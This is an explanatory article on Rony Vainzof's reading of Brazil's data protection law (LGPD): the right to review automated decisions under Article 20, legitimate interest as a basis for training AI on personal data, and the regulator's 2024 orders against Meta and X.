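# Rony Vainzof on Brazil's data protection law, automated decisions and AI training data

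## Who is Rony Vainzof, and which rules of the LGPD apply to AI?

Rony Vainzof is a Brazilian lawyer in São Paulo who specialises in digital law and data protection. His main subject is the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD, Lei 13.709/2018), Brazil's general data protection law, which sets the conditions under which companies and public bodies may use information about people. The LGPD has no chapter on AI, but many AI systems depend on personal data, both when developers train them and when companies use them to assess people. Since at least 2021 Vainzof has argued about how Brazilian law should treat these systems, first before Congress and for business federations, and later on the council that advises the data protection regulator.

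### Practice, federations and the council

Vainzof and Caio César Carvalho Lima founded VLK Advogados in August 2023, after both had worked at Opice Blum, according to the legal directory Legal 500. Best Lawyers' *Rony Vainzof* lists VLK as his current firm. VLK's clients often come from finance, retail and telecoms, according to Chambers, another directory. How the regulator interprets the LGPD on credit scoring, marketing and AI matters a good deal to companies in those sectors.

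Several of his other posts date from before the new firm. FecomercioSP's *Contribuição à Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal* (2022), which he signed in May for São Paulo state's federation of commerce, services and tourism, lists his positions at the time. He was the federation's data protection consultant. He was also a director of the defence and security department at FIESP, the state's federation of industries, and coordinated its working group on cyber defence. He coordinated a postgraduate programme in digital law at the Escola Paulista de Direito and an extension course on the LGPD at FIA, a business school. IAPP's *Rony Vainzof, CIPP/E, CIPM, FIP, CDPO/BR*, a profile on the site of an international association of privacy professionals, repeats most of this list but still names his old firm. Both documents place him in these posts around 2022, but neither shows that he still holds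 them.

Vainzof's public role is a seat on the CNPD, the multi-sector council that advises on national data protection policy. The council has 23 members and is attached to the ANPD, the data protection regulator (Data Privacy Brasil, 2024). Thirteen seats go to organised interests: three each for civil society, scientific institutions and employers' confederations, and two each for labour and for businesses concerned with data processing (ANPD, 2023). Vainzof represents business. He was on the council by October 2024, and on 17 June 2026 he signed, as a full member, the proposals that the council sent to the regulator (CNPD, 2026).

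### What he has written, and in whose name

Vainzof's texts on AI and data protection are mostly submissions to public bodies. The earliest used here, *Princípios, direitos e deveres para o uso de IA (PL 21/2020)* (2021), is a set of slides for a Chamber of Deputies hearing on a predecessor of the current AI bill. The fullest is a long annex to *Dados pessoais para o desenvolvimento econômico, tecnológico e a inovação* (Vainzof, Boava and colleagues, 2025), the report that a CNPD working group, GT5, delivered in February 2025.

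| Date | Text | Whose position |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2021 | Slides for the Chamber of Deputies, by Vainzof | His own proposals, filed under FIESP |
| 4 May 2022 | Submission to the Senate's commission of jurists on AI, sent on 6 May by FecomercioSP | The federation's, in his drafting |
| 10 January 2025 | AI case study, in the report by Vainzof and colleagues | His own |
| February 2025 | Case studies on credit, smart cities and health, in the same report | His own |
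| 4 February 2025 | Concluding opinion of GT5, in the same report | The working group's |
| 2025 | Further slides for the Chamber of Deputies | His own |
| 17 June 2026 | Proposals for the regulator's 2027–2028 agenda, published by CNPD | His own |

He has also coordinated three edited books, one each on AI, legal innovation and the data protection officer. IAPP credits him with an article on how Brazilian courts apply the LGPD.

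Vainzof alone signed the AI case study, with two researchers, Verônica Barros and Mateus Lamonica, supporting him. But for many pages at a stretch he summarises the ANPD on generative AI, the European Data Protection Board, the French and Hamburg authorities, and above all the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a privacy think tank with corporate members. Those summaries are evidence of what he thought worth relaying, and of his own view only where he adopts a point in his own voice, as he does in the conclusion.

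CIPL told the British regulator that the rule tying data to a stated purpose should leave room for later, compatible uses. Vainzof reported this, then wrote in his conclusion that the LGPD's principles should permit future uses compatible with the original purpose. The working group repeated his sentence in its opinion almost word for word, added a mention of AI training, and cited his case study in a footnote. The collective statement by Vainzof and his colleagues is therefore not independent support for the point.

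The 2026 proposals come with a similar warning. The CNPD voted on 25 June 2026 to send its members' texts to the ANPD together, but it stresses that the vote did not endorse the content of any of them.

### How GT5 worked

Vainzof coordinated GT5, a working group that the CNPD set up on 4 October 2024 to supply material for a National Policy on Data Protection and Privacy. Its theme was personal data for economic and technological development and innovation. The ANPD drafts the policy's guidelines and the CNPD contributes, according to the agenda of ABES (2025), the association of Brazilian software companies.

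Eight people took part in the group. Four came from the business and productive sectors, two from labour and one from the Senate; Isabella Henriques, from civil society, had the status of "participant". Over four months the group interviewed nine specialists, six of them from the ANPD, and collected written contributions from twelve organisations. Most were trade associations, including those for banks, credit bureaus, software companies and online advertisers, but the labour prosecutors' office and the children's rights organisation Instituto Alana also replied. Members then wrote twelve case studies, of which Vainzof wrote four. Each study covered examples of data use, the law in Brazil and abroad, and ways to improve both protection and legal certainty.

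The group produced an opinion of 38 points. It had direct access to ANPD staff, so its account of the regulator's thinking has some authority. As a sample of Brazilian views, the group leans towards companies that process data, and nobody on the members' list represented the scientific institutions.

### The law in outline

The LGPD applies to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, whom the law calls the *titular* (data subject). It sets stricter rules for sensitive data, which includes biometric data and data about health, religion, political opinion and sex life. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. When a bank scores loan applicants, the applicants are data subjects and the bank is a controller.

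Every controller must respect a set of principles, and Vainzof's credit study in the GT5 report shows what they demand in that example:

- Purpose: the bank needs a legitimate, specific and explicit aim, here the protection of credit, and must tell applicants what it is.
- Adequacy: what the bank actually does with the data must be compatible with the aim it announced. It may not divert repayment histories to some unrelated use.
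- Necessity: it may use only the minimum of data that the aim requires.
- Transparency: applicants must have clear, precise and accessible information about the processing.
- Non-discrimination: the score may not lead to unlawful or abusive discrimination.

In the AI case study, Vainzof adds data quality, which requires accurate and current data, and accountability, which requires the controller to show that its safeguards work.

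Besides respecting the principles, the controller needs a legal basis. Article 7 lists the bases for ordinary personal data, and Article 11 lists a separate set for sensitive data. They include consent, public policy, the performance of a contract, the protection of health and the prevention of fraud. Article 7 also includes the protection of credit, which is not a basis in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and legitimate interest, which needs no consent but requires a documented balancing test. Neither of these two bases extends to sensitive data. Vainzof rests much of his case for AI training on legitimate interest.

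Data subjects can ask whether a controller holds data on them, see that data, and have errors corrected and excessive data deleted. They can withdraw consent, and can object to processing that rests on another basis only if the controller has broken the law. Article 20 also lets them request a review of certain automated decisions.

The ANPD enforces these rules. It issues regulations and guidance, investigates, and can fine companies or order them to stop a practice. In July 2024, it suspended Meta's use of personal data for AI training. The CNPD can only advise and propose priority topics when the ANPD plans its work. The ANPD's note on its next agenda cites this right to propose topics (ANPD, 2026).

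Brazil has since turned the ANPD from an Authority into an Agency and given it new duties over children's safety online and the conduct of internet platforms. The CNPD asked that these duties not displace unfinished work on the LGPD. Vainzof raises a similar concern in his own contribution, saying that several important topics have been delayed because the agenda was too broad for a regulator still building its staff.

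### Innovation as a foundation of the law

Vainzof's reading of the LGPD starts from Article 2, which lists the foundations of data protection in Brazil. The first is respect for privacy, and item V is economic and technological development and innovation. GT5 took its theme from item V. Its opinion concludes that the law has two main objectives, to protect fundamental rights and to let lawful processing generate value, and that national policy should balance them. The group adds that nobody should read the LGPD as an obstacle to development.

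The premise is common in Brazilian business. ABES also calls personal data strategic assets and wants the national policy to treat them that way. In the AI case study, Vainzof uses the premise to warn that an excessively conservative guideline from the regulator would hold back responsible uses. He considers the processing of personal data in AI systems indispensable to Brazil's development.

Item V supports part of this, since a regulator that ignored innovation altogether would be ignoring the statute. It is harder to justify treating a "foundation" as a "main objective", because Article 1 of the LGPD names only one objective, the protection of liberty, privacy and the free development of personality. Item V can help decide how strictly to read a principle such as necessity, but it doesn't give controllers a legal basis for processing data. The group concedes this by limiting the second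 objective to lawful processing.

Alexandre Boava, a labour representative in GT5, accepted most of the opinion but voted against tax breaks for companies with data protection certificates, priority for compliant firms in public contracts, and a public ranking of the best performers. On the tax breaks, he argued that data protection is a fundamental right and that the state should not encourage it through economic rewards. He also worried that large firms would collect the rewards. Vainzof, by contrast, sees rights and competitiveness as reinforcing each other. He told the ANPD in 2026 that companies that know the rules protect people better.

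### More than Article 20

Public discussion of the LGPD and AI often begins with Article 20, because it deals directly with automated decisions. Vainzof argues that the analysis must also cover the law's principles, its legal bases and the other rights of data subjects. In the AI case study, he credits the ANPD with confirming this in its consultation on AI, which ANPD (2024) extended to 24 January 2025, two weeks after he signed the study. The ANPD's project started from its legal duty to regulate the LGPD, particularly Article 20, but the plan also left room for other documents on AI (ANPD, 2025).

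The ANPD, as Vainzof summarises it, finds personal data at several stages of a generative model's life: when a developer scrapes web pages for training material, when it builds and refines the model, when users type personal details into a prompt or share the answers, and when someone has to decide whether the data can be deleted. A chatbot trained on old social media posts may never be used to make a decision about the people who wrote them. In that case Article 20 gives those people no rights, but the requirements of purpose, necessity, transparency and a legal basis still apply from the moment the data is collected.

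His list of enforcement cases supports this. Of the eight he describes, only an Italian fine against a food delivery company centred on human intervention in automated decisions. The rest concern matters such as scraping without a legal basis, collecting faces for recognition software, and a Hungarian bank's use of AI to analyse customers' calls without clearly telling them. In his 2021 slides, Vainzof had already cited a Dutch ruling that struck down a government system for detecting welfare fraud. The faults he listed were a lack of proportionality, transparency and data minimisation.

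The LGPD applies to an AI system only where personal data are involved. Agricultural or weather models may use none. How far the law applies to large language models is disputed. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in 2024 that such a model does not store personal data, because training converts text into numerical relations between fragments of words. In December of that year the European Data Protection Board took a stricter position, saying that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that its developer must show that the chance of extracting such data is insignificant. Vainzof describes both positions and concludes only that there is real doubt about which phases involve personal data.

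By June 2026 that doubt had led Vainzof to ask for rules. In his contribution to the CNPD proposals, he ranks AI first among the subjects the ANPD should regulate. He writes that the LGPD already applies to AI that processes personal data but does not sufficiently resolve the technical and legal problems of current models. He wants the ANPD to treat collection, training, deployment and retraining as separate phases, because the same data may carry a different risk in each. He argues that without such rules, companies will learn what the law requires only from inspections, lawsuits and sanctions.

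## What does he think Article 20 gives a person judged by an algorithm?

When software alone has made a decision about someone, Article 20 of the LGPD lets them ask for a review of the decision and an explanation of the criteria behind it. Vainzof has put more weight on the explanation. The original text of the law provided for a human reviewer, but the current text does not, and neither do the recommendations in his AI and credit studies.

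### What the article says

Article 20 gives people a right to review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing of personal data. It expressly includes decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality.

The LGPD does not say how much human involvement stops a decision from being "solely" automated. Wimmer and Doneda (2021), in *“Falhas de IA” e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas*, look to Europe, where the GDPR has a similar condition. Miriam Wimmer was then a director of the ANPD, and Danilo Doneda had coordinated the draft bill on which the LGPD was built. They report that a working party of European data protection authorities said in 2018 that token human involvement does not count. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must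 consider all the relevant data. The British regulator still considers a decision fully automated if an employee only types in the data, but not if the employee weighs the result before applying it. These interpretations do not bind Brazil, but without a similar one, a bank could avoid Article 20 by having a clerk click "confirm" on every score.

The phrase "affects their interests" is just as open to interpretation. Almada and Maranhão (2023), in *Contribuições e limites da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, take it to cover any interest that the law recognises, at least until courts or the regulator narrow it. Wimmer and Doneda ask whether even a trivial interest would count.

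A review also does more than correct wrong data. A decision to reject a job applicant can be unlawful or unsuitable, but it isn't true or false the way a date of birth is. Almada and Maranhão therefore see the review as a check on the whole process that led to the decision, even if the reviewer ends up agreeing with it. They add that the article covers creating a profile as well as using it. If a bank manager personally refuses a loan based on an automated score, the customer could still ask for a review of the score.

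Paragraph 1 requires the controller, on request, to give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures used for the automated decision, subject to commercial and industrial secrets. If the controller cites secrecy to withhold this information, paragraph 2 allows the ANPD to audit the system, but only to look for discrimination.

### How the human reviewer dropped out

The law Congress passed in 2018 provided for review "by a natural person". Later that year the president removed those words through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but that Congress must turn into law. When Congress did so in 2019, it put human review back in a new paragraph 3. The president vetoed the paragraph. Both houses then voted to restore it, but according to Almada and Maranhão the vote fell short of the absolute majority needed to override a veto. They conclude that the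 legislature ended up rejecting a right to human review.

The reasons given for the veto, which Wimmer and Doneda quote, were that human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business models unviable, especially those of startups. The other stated concern was that it would disturb credit-risk analysis and reduce the supply of credit, with effects on inflation and monetary policy.

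Part of this case is weaker than it looks, because the ANPD could have gone easier on startups. The vetoed paragraph left the details to the regulator, which was to consider the nature and size of the company or the volume of its processing. People would also have had to request a review, so the cost would have depended on how many did, which the quoted reasons do not estimate. Wimmer and Doneda instead criticize the paragraph because its criteria were all economic and none concerned how badly a decision might hurt the person.

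The European rule starts from the opposite end.

| | LGPD, Article 20 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Allows automated decisions and offers a review afterwards | Gives a right not to be subject to them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws |
| Decisions covered | Any that affect the person's interests | Those with legal or similarly significant effects |
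| Human involvement | Not guaranteed | Available on request under the contract and consent exceptions |
| Explanation | Criteria and procedures, on request, subject to trade secrets | Information about the logic involved, under Article 15; scholars dispute whether there is a right to have an individual decision explained |

Brazil's law thus covers more decisions than Europe's but offers a weaker remedy. This gives the business case some support, because requiring human review whenever a decision affects an "interest" would be a heavier duty than anything European companies face. But it doesn't explain why Brazil doesn't require human review even for the most serious decisions.

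### Vainzof's reading

In the AI case study, Vainzof calls fully automated decisions one of the most critical points for people's rights. He writes that those affected are entitled to understand the criteria and request a review, in order to avoid or reduce errors, bias and unlawful discrimination. He does not say who should conduct the review.

Point 10 of the GT5 opinion, which is the group's position, mostly repeats the statute. It stresses that controllers should explain their criteria and procedures on request, with the same exception for secrets. It adds only that the information should also cover the right to ask for a review, which paragraph 1 does not require. This addition is useful to people who have never heard of Article 20, although they would still have to ask for the information first.

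His emphasis is clearest in the minutes of a GT5 meeting on 13 November 2024. The guest, Renan Kalil of the federal labour prosecutors' office, described how ride and delivery platforms block their workers. The companies say only that the worker has broken the terms of use, and the worker often has to sue to find out how. Some platforms pay an outside firm for background checks that search by name rather than taxpayer number, so they block people for what a namesake did. Other blocks are automatic, for instance when a driver turns down too many rides or his average rating falls below a threshold.

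Kalil argued that merely citing the terms of use does not satisfy Article 20. He also said the word "professional" in the article covers self-employed workers as well as employees. He cited two Dutch decisions that required companies such as Uber to justify their sanctions, based on Article 22 of the GDPR.

Vainzof asked Kalil for his sources and raised the lack of transparency himself. He then mentioned a recent ruling by the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for ordinary federal law. According to the court's announcement of 15 July 2024, a platform may suspend a driver immediately for a serious act but must guarantee him a defence. Vainzof then suggested that making paragraph 1 effective was perhaps one of the main points, according to the minutes in the report by Vainzof and colleagues.

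The suggestion fits the problem Kalil described. A driver who learns that the platform has confused him with someone else can prove it in a day, but without that information he may need a lawsuit. The ruling goes further than paragraph 1, however, because a defence requires the platform to consider the driver's answer as well as explain the accusation.

### A refused loan

Vainzof's credit study, signed on 18 December 2024, makes it possible to follow one case through. Suppose that a bank's software refuses a woman a loan because her credit score is too low. She can ask the bank:

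- which databases it used, and what they hold about her;
- to correct anything wrong or out of date;
- what criteria and procedures led to the refusal;
- to review the refusal.

She can also object if the bank used sensitive data, such as her health records, which the credit-protection basis does not cover.

Vainzof argues that a bank may keep its credit-scoring formula secret, relying on an STJ judgment of 12 November 2014 that he calls paradigmatic. The court held that credit scoring is a statistical method for estimating risk, that lenders need no prior consent to use it, and that the mathematical formulas and statistical models are business secrets. But a consumer who asks must receive a clear and precise account of the databases used, so that she can check the facts, correct them, or give the market a better picture of her ability to pay.

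This works well if the file is wrong. If it lists someone else's debt, she can find the entry and have it removed, and she may get the loan after a new calculation. If the file is right, she learns much less. The bank might tell her that it considers income, existing debts and missed payments, but she would still not know which of them led to the rejection or what she would have to change.

The 2014 judgment cannot settle how much more she is owed, because it came four years before the LGPD. Paragraph 1 now requires information about "criteria" and "procedures", which should mean more than a list of databases, but it also protects secrets. Vainzof discusses the judgment alongside the LGPD without saying whether the law changed what must be disclosed and what can stay secret. He does describe a similar conflict in the United States, between trade secrets and the transparency that fairness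 requires.

Fabiana Cebrian, who heads the ANPD's technology and research unit, told GT5 in December 2024 that the policy debate should cover who sets the criteria when a decision rests on a probability. In her example of credit analysis, a score only estimates how likely someone is to default, and the lender chooses the cut-off below which it refuses credit. This suggests one possible limit on disclosure, since the lender could reveal the cut-off and how far the applicant fell short of it without revealing the model.

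Vainzof also wants the national policy to recognise that broader and more varied data make credit analysis more accurate. That may be true, but such data also make refusals harder to explain. Almada and Maranhão point out that when a decision draws on hundreds of variables, it can be difficult to identify the one that led to a rejection. They see promise in explainable AI, a set of techniques that reduce a complex model's behaviour to something people can follow, though they note research showing the limits of such explanations. Vainzof recommends these techniques too, and a lender that follows his advice on broader data will need them to make some of its refusals easier to explain.

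### Does an explanation protect her without a human?

Since the veto, a bank can argue that it has met its duty if it runs the application through software again. Wimmer and Doneda reported in 2021 that Brazilian lawyers were still arguing over whether the law allows an automated review of an automated decision. If it does, the review can protect the applicant from an error of fact if the data is corrected first, but applying the same rule to the same data will normally produce the same answer.

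Kalil gave GT5 examples of bad rules. One company used AI to sort CVs for warehouse jobs, and the system gave so much weight to gender that women stopped getting interviews. Software that monitored warehouse productivity penalised pregnant workers and workers with disabilities for missing its targets. In the second case the data may have been accurate. An explanation would expose the problem, but somebody would still need the power to set the result aside.

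Wimmer and Doneda give the best account of when the reviewer should be human. They distinguish errors caused by poor data or programming from decisions that depend on values, context or compassion, which they think machines cannot grasp. Human involvement in those decisions can be an ethical requirement in itself, even if the software makes few mistakes. They would consider the effect on fundamental rights, the risk of discrimination, whether the harm is reversible, and how much the decision depends on subjective judgement.

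They do not want a human involved in every case. Transparency, a low impact on rights, and a real say for the affected person in how the system works can each justify lighter involvement. They also say a human reviewer may achieve little because the model is too opaque to check, there are too many cases, or the reviewer too readily assumes that the computer is right. Review can also come after the harm has become irreversible.

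Their argument supports Vainzof's view on small decisions. If a shop's software refuses someone a modest instalment plan, a clear explanation and a chance to correct the data may be enough. The argument supports him much less when a driver loses his income or a family is refused a mortgage, because the effects are serious and the person may have a good answer that the software has no field for.

A footnote in Vainzof's credit study summarises the European Union's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which lets consumers obtain human intervention in automated credit assessments, have the decision explained, give their own view and ask for a review. His recommendations keep the explanation and the possibility of questioning a harmful decision, but they omit human intervention, and he doesn't say why. The directive also weakens the claim that human review is unworkable for lenders, at least where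 it is required only for a defined class of serious decisions.

### When a human makes the final decision

Many lenders and employers use software to advise a person who then decides. If that person has a real role in the decision, Article 20 gives no right to have it reviewed. Vainzof's AI case study says that the LGPD still requires safeguards in these cases, and that controllers must identify and reduce the risks of combining human and machine. The study credits Almada and Maranhão for these points and for the rest of its list of good practices.

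Their argument starts from Article 46 of the LGPD, which requires controllers to take technical, administrative and security measures against unlawful or inadequate processing, from the design of a product until the end of its use. They read it together with the law's principle of prevention. A partly automated decision can harm people just as a fully automated one can, so the duty to prevent harm applies to both. For a bank, this could mean training the staff who use the scores, defining who may overrule them, opening a channel for complaints, and checking the results for discriminatory patterns. The bank doesn't have to offer a separate review, because the employee can already reconsider the case.

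Under the list, controllers should also consider harm that builds up over many decisions and may fall on a whole group. Vainzof presents this as a requirement of Article 49. The article itself requires only that systems meet standards of security, good practice and governance and the law's general principles. The duty to consider cumulative harm is the two scholars' interpretation. It is sensible, since Article 20 covers only the individual and is poorly suited to group discrimination. But these duties fall on the bank and do not give the refused applicant a right to demand a review.

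### The regulator's consultation

The ANPD opened its consultation on AI and automated decisions on 6 November 2024, a week before Kalil spoke to GT5. It asked 15 questions about the LGPD's principles, legal bases, the rights of data subjects, and good practice. It received 124 contributions, 70 of them from people who said they were answering for an organisation that processes data. Half of the participants were individuals, a quarter were private companies, 22% non-profit organisations and 3% public bodies.

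People's ability to use Article 20 depends on transparency. Respondents agreed that people should receive information they can understand, and that controllers should run accessible channels through which people can exercise their rights. They disagreed about how much detail to give. Some favoured layers of information, so that each reader could choose how much detail to read, while others warned that too much technical detail could undermine protective measures.

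According to the ANPD's summary, they also disagreed on whether the LGPD requires companies to tell people that they use AI at all. This matters for Vainzof's approach because paragraph 1 works only on request, and a woman who thinks a bank manager turned her down has no reason to ask about an algorithm. To make the paragraph effective, as he suggested, the ANPD would first have to require companies to tell people when a decision is automated.

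The subject was item 7 on the regulator's agenda for 2025–2026, yet Vainzof was still asking for rules in June 2026. He proposed dividing them by phase, which would help with training data. But an applicant refused by an algorithm also needs the rules to define "solely", set the minimum content of an explanation, and specify which cases deserve human review.

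## On what legal basis does he think personal data may train AI?

Vainzof favours legitimate interest, which needs no consent, as the legal basis for training AI on personal data. That basis does not cover sensitive data, which leaves a large gap, because ordinary social media posts often reveal a person's religion, politics or health.

### From data to legitimate interest

His argument appears in the AI case study of the report by Vainzof and colleagues. The working group, GT5, adopted most of it and added a claim about consent.

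| Step | Outside sources he uses | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Models need large and varied data, some of it personal | CIPL and three economists | Vainzof |
| Consent scales badly and tires people out | CIPL | Vainzof; GT5 on fatigue |
| No legal basis ranks above another | None | GT5, point 24 |
| Legitimate interest can serve, with a balancing test and safeguards | CIPL, the French regulator CNIL, the European Data Protection Board | Vainzof; GT5, point 24 |
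| Purpose and necessity should allow compatible later uses | CIPL | Vainzof; GT5, point 23 |

Most of the reasoning comes from CIPL, the think tank with corporate members. Companies that train models would benefit from its conclusions, so each of its arguments needs checking.

Few people dispute that models need a lot of data, but it is less clear that the data must be personal. CIPL concedes that many models run mostly on data about farming, transport or the environment. But it says that a language model must be trained on text about people to use names correctly, and that filtering out personal data can make it worse at handling language. Filtering is also difficult, because software must determine whether a word is a name and whether the person is real or fictional, alive or dead. This is a good argument for using some personal data, but it doesn't show that a model needs the posts of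 private individuals, since books and newspapers also contain many names.

CIPL gives three reasons against relying on consent. People cannot foresee and approve every later use of their data. The explanations they receive are too long and complex to absorb, which produces "consent fatigue". One person's choice can also affect others, as when a company needs consent to run fraud checks. The fraud example has little to do with training AI, and the LGPD already has a separate basis for preventing fraud.

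Whether the other two reasons hold depends on who is asking for consent. A developer that scrapes the open web has no practical way to ask millions of strangers, and Vainzof's study gives scraping as its example of a case where consent is hard to apply. A social network, however, can message every user, and one clear question about AI training would hardly tire them. Idec's *Utilização compulsória de dados de consumidores para treinamento de inteligência artificial* (2024), a complaint by a Brazilian consumer group against Meta, suggests that people could agree to share their data when they choose to use an AI tool.

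GT5's claim that no legal basis ranks above another goes further than Vainzof's own study, where he warns only against putting consent ahead of other valid bases. The claim fits ordinary data, for which Article 7 lists alternative bases, better than it fits sensitive data. To process sensitive data without consent, a controller must show that the processing is "indispensable" for one of a few listed purposes, according to *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank.

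Vainzof draws on regulators' guidance for the conditions of legitimate interest. In his summary of CNIL's guidance, the interest must be lawful, clear, precise, real and present, the developer must need the data to pursue it, and the effect on people must not be disproportionate. A commercial motive is acceptable if it is connected to the organisation's mission and benefits the community. The developer must also consider what people reasonably expect, and may need extra measures such as audits, pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes) or steps to stop the model from repeating personal data.

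He also describes a report by the European Data Protection Board's task force on ChatGPT. OpenAI had relied on legitimate interest, and the task force recommended safeguards such as avoiding sensitive sources and anonymising data first. Both European bodies treat legitimate interest as available in principle, but a developer must still show that its project qualifies.

The opinion records no dissent on points 23 and 24, not even from Alexandre Boava. The group cited CIPL's paper on consent in footnotes to both points.

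### Is training a compatible later use?

Vainzof says the LGPD already forbids only incompatible later uses of personal data, so his call to permit compatible ones changes little by itself. Someone still has to decide whether AI training is compatible with the reason people shared their data, and GT5 did not settle this in point 23.

According to Vainzof, CIPL considers training a general-purpose model a legitimate purpose in itself, because the developer cannot list every use in advance. Idec argues that training is only a means, so a company that cites only training has not stated its purpose. Idec quotes ANPD guidance that defines a purpose as the specific aim a controller wants to achieve, judged in a concrete situation.

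Idec's view is closer to the law's requirement of a specific purpose, but a strict version would make it almost impossible to train general-purpose models on personal data. CIPL's proposal that developers document a model's intended and unsuitable uses could partly remedy this, because people could then hold developers to what they documented. But a legitimate purpose can still be incompatible with an earlier one. A company may have a lawful reason to build a chatbot that has nothing to do with why someone posted a holiday photo.

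There is a similar dispute over the principle of necessity. CIPL says developers should use only as much personal data as the model's quality requires, but need not use less. In its study of generative AI, which Vainzof also summarises, the ANPD does not treat the principle as a ban on large datasets. It asks developers to consider before training how to exclude personal data that serves no purpose.

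ANPD reports that respondents to its consultation on AI disagreed about the principle. Some thought it incompatible with large-scale training. Others accepted large volumes of data if the developer had a legitimate purpose and adequate safeguards, and some wanted to reinterpret the principle so that developers could collect more. One respondent said that the mere possibility of training AI in future does not justify storing personal data, and cannot legalise data that a company already holds unlawfully. Vainzof's proposal needs a similar limit, because otherwise a company could keep everything it has ever collected in case a later model might use it.

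### A firm scrapes public posts

Suppose a firm scrapes two million public posts to train a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions in Portuguese. Idec divides the test for legitimate interest under Article 10 into four stages, which the firm could work through as follows:

1. Purpose: it states a lawful and concrete aim. "Answering shoppers' questions" will pass more easily than "developing AI".
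2. Necessity: it uses as little personal data as it can. It might delete usernames, or license text from a publisher if that works as well.
3. Balancing: it weighs its interest against the authors' rights and expectations. Someone who reviews a restaurant expects strangers to read the review. Someone who writes to relatives on an open profile may not.
4. Safeguards: it publishes a clear notice, offers an easy way to opt out and filters the chatbot's answers for personal details.

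The restaurant reviews could pass the balancing test. But the firm also has a post in which a woman names the church where she was baptised. Her religion is sensitive data, and Article 11 does not include legitimate interest as a basis for processing such data, so the balancing test cannot justify using the post.

Vainzof acknowledges this limit in his discussion of legal bases, where he calls it particularly relevant to AI training, and again in a footnote about the ChatGPT task force. The task force thought developers might be able to use sensitive data that people had manifestly made public, if the developers filtered it properly. Vainzof warns that in Brazil they would need another legal basis. He recommends legitimate interest in his conclusion without mentioning the limit, and GT5 also omits it from point 24.

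The firm will have difficulty finding that other basis. Besides consent, Article 11 covers legal obligations, public policy, studies by research bodies, the exercise of rights, the protection of life, health care, and fraud prevention in identity checks. A university might qualify as a research body, but training a shopping chatbot does not easily fit any of these grounds. The firm must then either get consent, which is hard for scraped data, or keep such posts out of the training set.

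Filtering is the more realistic option, and Vainzof lists several techniques that would help, including anonymisation and synthetic data. But CIPL describes how hard it is to find personal data in large datasets, which suggests that filters would miss some religious posts. The firm will also have collected the woman's post before recognising it as sensitive, and the study does not explain which legal basis covers that collection. CIPL even recommends using sensitive data, under strict controls, to reduce bias in models, and Vainzof reports this without naming a Brazilian legal basis for it.

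### The order against Meta

The ANPD faced the same problem on a much larger scale in 2024. On 4 June Meta told users in the European Union and the United Kingdom that from 26 June it would train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram data. The Austrian group noyb complained to 11 national authorities, and Meta suspended the plan in Europe after making a commitment to the Irish regulator. Idec says Brazilian users received no notice.

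Idec sent its complaint on 26 June to the ANPD, the consumer secretariat Senacon and the competition authority Cade. It argued that photos contain biometric data, which legitimate interest cannot cover, and that users do not expect a social network to feed their posts to a generative model. To object, users had to take nine unintuitive steps and give a reason. Idec wanted Meta to ask for consent first. It also called the practice abusive under consumer law and warned that Meta's store of data could keep competitors out.

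Brazil's data protection regulator, ANPD, opened its inspection of Meta on its own initiative, according to Future of Privacy Forum. On 2 July, ANPD (2024) ordered the company to suspend its use of personal data for AI training. Vainzof says the fine for disobeying was R$50,000 a day.

The board followed a vote by its director Miriam Wimmer. Data Privacy Brasil's *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024), a research and advocacy group's statement supporting the order, quotes her main finding. She saw strong signs that legitimate interest did not support the training, because Meta was processing sensitive data, violating people's legitimate expectations, and not respecting the principles of purpose and necessity.

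On expectations, the ANPD noted that people had shared their posts mainly with family and friends, in some cases long before the new policy. It also found problems beyond the legal basis:

- Meta had notified Europeans by email and in the app, but Brazilians could learn of the change only by visiting its privacy pages.
- Brazilians needed eight steps to reach the objection form, by the regulator's count.
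- Meta had not explained how the training served the best interests of children and adolescents, or how it would reduce the risks to them.

Meta asked the board to reconsider. On 10 July the board refused, because Meta had proposed safeguards without giving a date or showing that they were in place. The board gave Meta five more working days.

On 30 August, after Meta submitted a compliance plan, the board lifted the suspension for adults' data. Meta promised to notify users by email and in the app at least 30 days before the new processing began. It would also give users and non-users a link to a simpler objection form, pseudonymise data before training, and guard against attempts to re-identify people. The board left the question of whether legitimate interest can justify AI training to the main inspection, which continued after the suspension ended.

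Vainzof describes the case in one paragraph of his list of enforcement actions. He sets out the ANPD's reasons accurately, including the unequal treatment of Brazilians and Europeans, but does not say whether he agrees with them. He also leaves out the August decision, although he signed the study more than four months later and the decision would have helped his argument.

His view of legitimate interest is compatible with Wimmer's reasons. She found that Meta had probably failed to meet the conditions, so a developer that does meet them could still rely on legitimate interest. The measures the board accepted in August are also the kind of mitigation he recommends.

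His view of later use is harder to defend. Wimmer thought the training probably breached the principle of purpose. Data Privacy Brasil calls it a secondary use for a completely different purpose, and a substantial violation when the company does not announce it clearly, broadly and specifically. Meta's new notices address the complaint about communication, but they do not change why someone posted a family photo ten years ago, so for old posts the plan depends on people objecting in time.

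Neither Vainzof nor the August decision resolves the problem of sensitive data. In July the ANPD reasoned that public posts, images and videos might reveal political, religious or sexual preferences and therefore count as sensitive. In August it let training on adults' posts resume and deferred the risks to sensitive data to its inspection. Notices and pseudonymisation make harm less likely, but on a strict reading of Article 11 they do not provide the missing legal basis.

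### X and the data of minors

The August decision kept the ban on training with data from people under 18, and the ANPD later applied the same limit to X. Vainzof recounts that the ANPD began investigating the platform in July 2024, after X changed its privacy policy to share users' data automatically with its AI, Grok. In October the ANPD asked X to explain new terms, due to take effect on 15 November, that would make this use compulsory. On 17 December it ordered X to immediately stop training Grok on minors' data. Vainzof reports this decision, too, without judging it.

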